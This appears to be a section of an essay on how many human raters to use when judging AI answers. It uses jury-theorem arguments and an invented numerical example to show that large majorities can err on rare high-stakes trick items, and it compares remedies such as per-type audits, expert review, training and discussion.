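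| Raters | Routine mistakes | Grave mistakes | Total, grave × 1 | Total, grave × 5 | Total, grave × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142.5 | 32.5 | 175 | 305 | 793 |
| 3 | 57.7 | 35.9 | 94 | 237 | 776 |
| 7 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 52 | 212 | 812 |
| 13 | 1.2 | 43.5 | 45 | 219 | 872 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 47 | 235 | 940 |

Going from one rater to 25 removes about 142 routine mistakes and adds about 14 grave ones. Twenty-five raters are therefore worse than one if a grave mistake is more than about ten times as bad as a routine one. The best number of raters falls as grave mistakes matter more, from 13 to seven to three in the table. If a grave mistake is more than about 25 times as bad as a routine one, one rater is best.

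Several writers allow for unequal stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general standard in which the value of each decision depends on the facts, so that convicting an innocent person can count as worse than acquitting a guilty one. Estlund requires a democracy to do better than chance when decisions are weighted by importance. On this view, good decisions on the most serious matters can make up for poor ones elsewhere.

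In the example, by contrast, the majority of 25 scores below a coin toss by Estlund's standard if a grave answer is more than about 22 times as important as a routine one, even though the majority is right on 95% of the answers. Weighting items by importance can therefore make the weak claim false even when it is true with equal weights. Giving rare items extra weight can also make the harm from extra votes easier to see, as in Peng and colleagues' coding checks.

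Koriat's experiments did not involve AI answers, so they cannot show how often people's ratings of AI answers resemble the invented example. Finding out would take ratings of AI answers whose quality is known independently, with separate results for each type of item.

### Treating grave items differently

Koriat's participants could seldom identify trick items, but high-stakes items are usually much easier to recognise. A rater can see that a question concerns a drug dose without knowing the right dose. An organiser can therefore treat high-stakes items differently without knowing which items the majority gets wrong.

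The simplest step is to report accuracy separately for each type of item. A random audit of 300 of the 1,000 answers would include about 15 grave ones. With 25 raters per answer, overall accuracy would still be about 95%, but a breakdown by type would show that the majority was wrong on about 14 of those 15. Checking all 50 grave answers would give a better estimate. The organiser must define the types by features that are visible before the vote. Even then, the average for a type can hide trick items within it.

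Limiting the number of votes per item reduces the harm from trick items, but in the example no limit can raise accuracy on grave answers above the 35% of a single rater. Choosing the limit also requires a good estimate of how competence varies across items and how much each kind of mistake matters. Small panels may have another advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that members of large, anonymous bodies can feel less responsible and make less effort. The jury theorem does not account for this effect because it assumes that competence does not depend on group size.

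Sending grave answers to experts can do more. Suppose a screening rule sends 80% of the grave answers and 10% of the routine ones, 135 in all, to one expert each, and panels of 25 judge the rest. If the experts are right 90% of the time on both types, the expected number of grave mistakes falls from 47 to about 13, with about ten routine mistakes. If the experts share the other raters' misconception and are right on only 35% of the grave answers, the expected number of grave mistakes is about 35. That is still fewer than 47, but only because one expert judges each answer, whereas a large panel of such experts would be wrong on almost every grave answer.

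Estlund raises a political objection to relying on experts, aimed at John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education improves judgment but argues that the educated may also have biases that do more harm than their education does good, and that some of these biases may be impossible to test for. Estlund considers this doubt enough to defeat the proposal, because political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept. The objection has less force against using experts to rate AI answers, since an auditor who knows the right answers can measure whether the experts do better.

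Better training for the ordinary raters is another option, but its benefit depends on whether it lifts competence past one half. If training raises competence on the grave answers from 0.35 to 0.45, the accuracy of a 25-person majority on them rises from 6% to 31%. If it raises competence to 0.55, the majority's accuracy reaches 69%. In a very large group, the majority would still almost always be wrong at 0.45, but almost always right at 0.55.

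Discussion works best when people hold different pieces of the answer. Estlund's blind men could probably identify the elephant if they told one another what they had felt, although voting would not help them. In Landemore's example, the film *Twelve Angry Men*, one juror's doubts lead the others to re-examine the evidence and change their verdict. Both writers base much of their case for democracy on discussion, which can work even when most people start out wrong.

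By contrast, discussion made answers to trick items worse in Koriat's experiments, where participants could seldom prove the right answer to one another. When raters judge AI answers, discussion may therefore help more with a calculation that one rater can demonstrate to the others than with a plausible medical claim that none of them can check. If raters record their answers before and after discussion, an auditor can find out which types of item they answer better afterwards.
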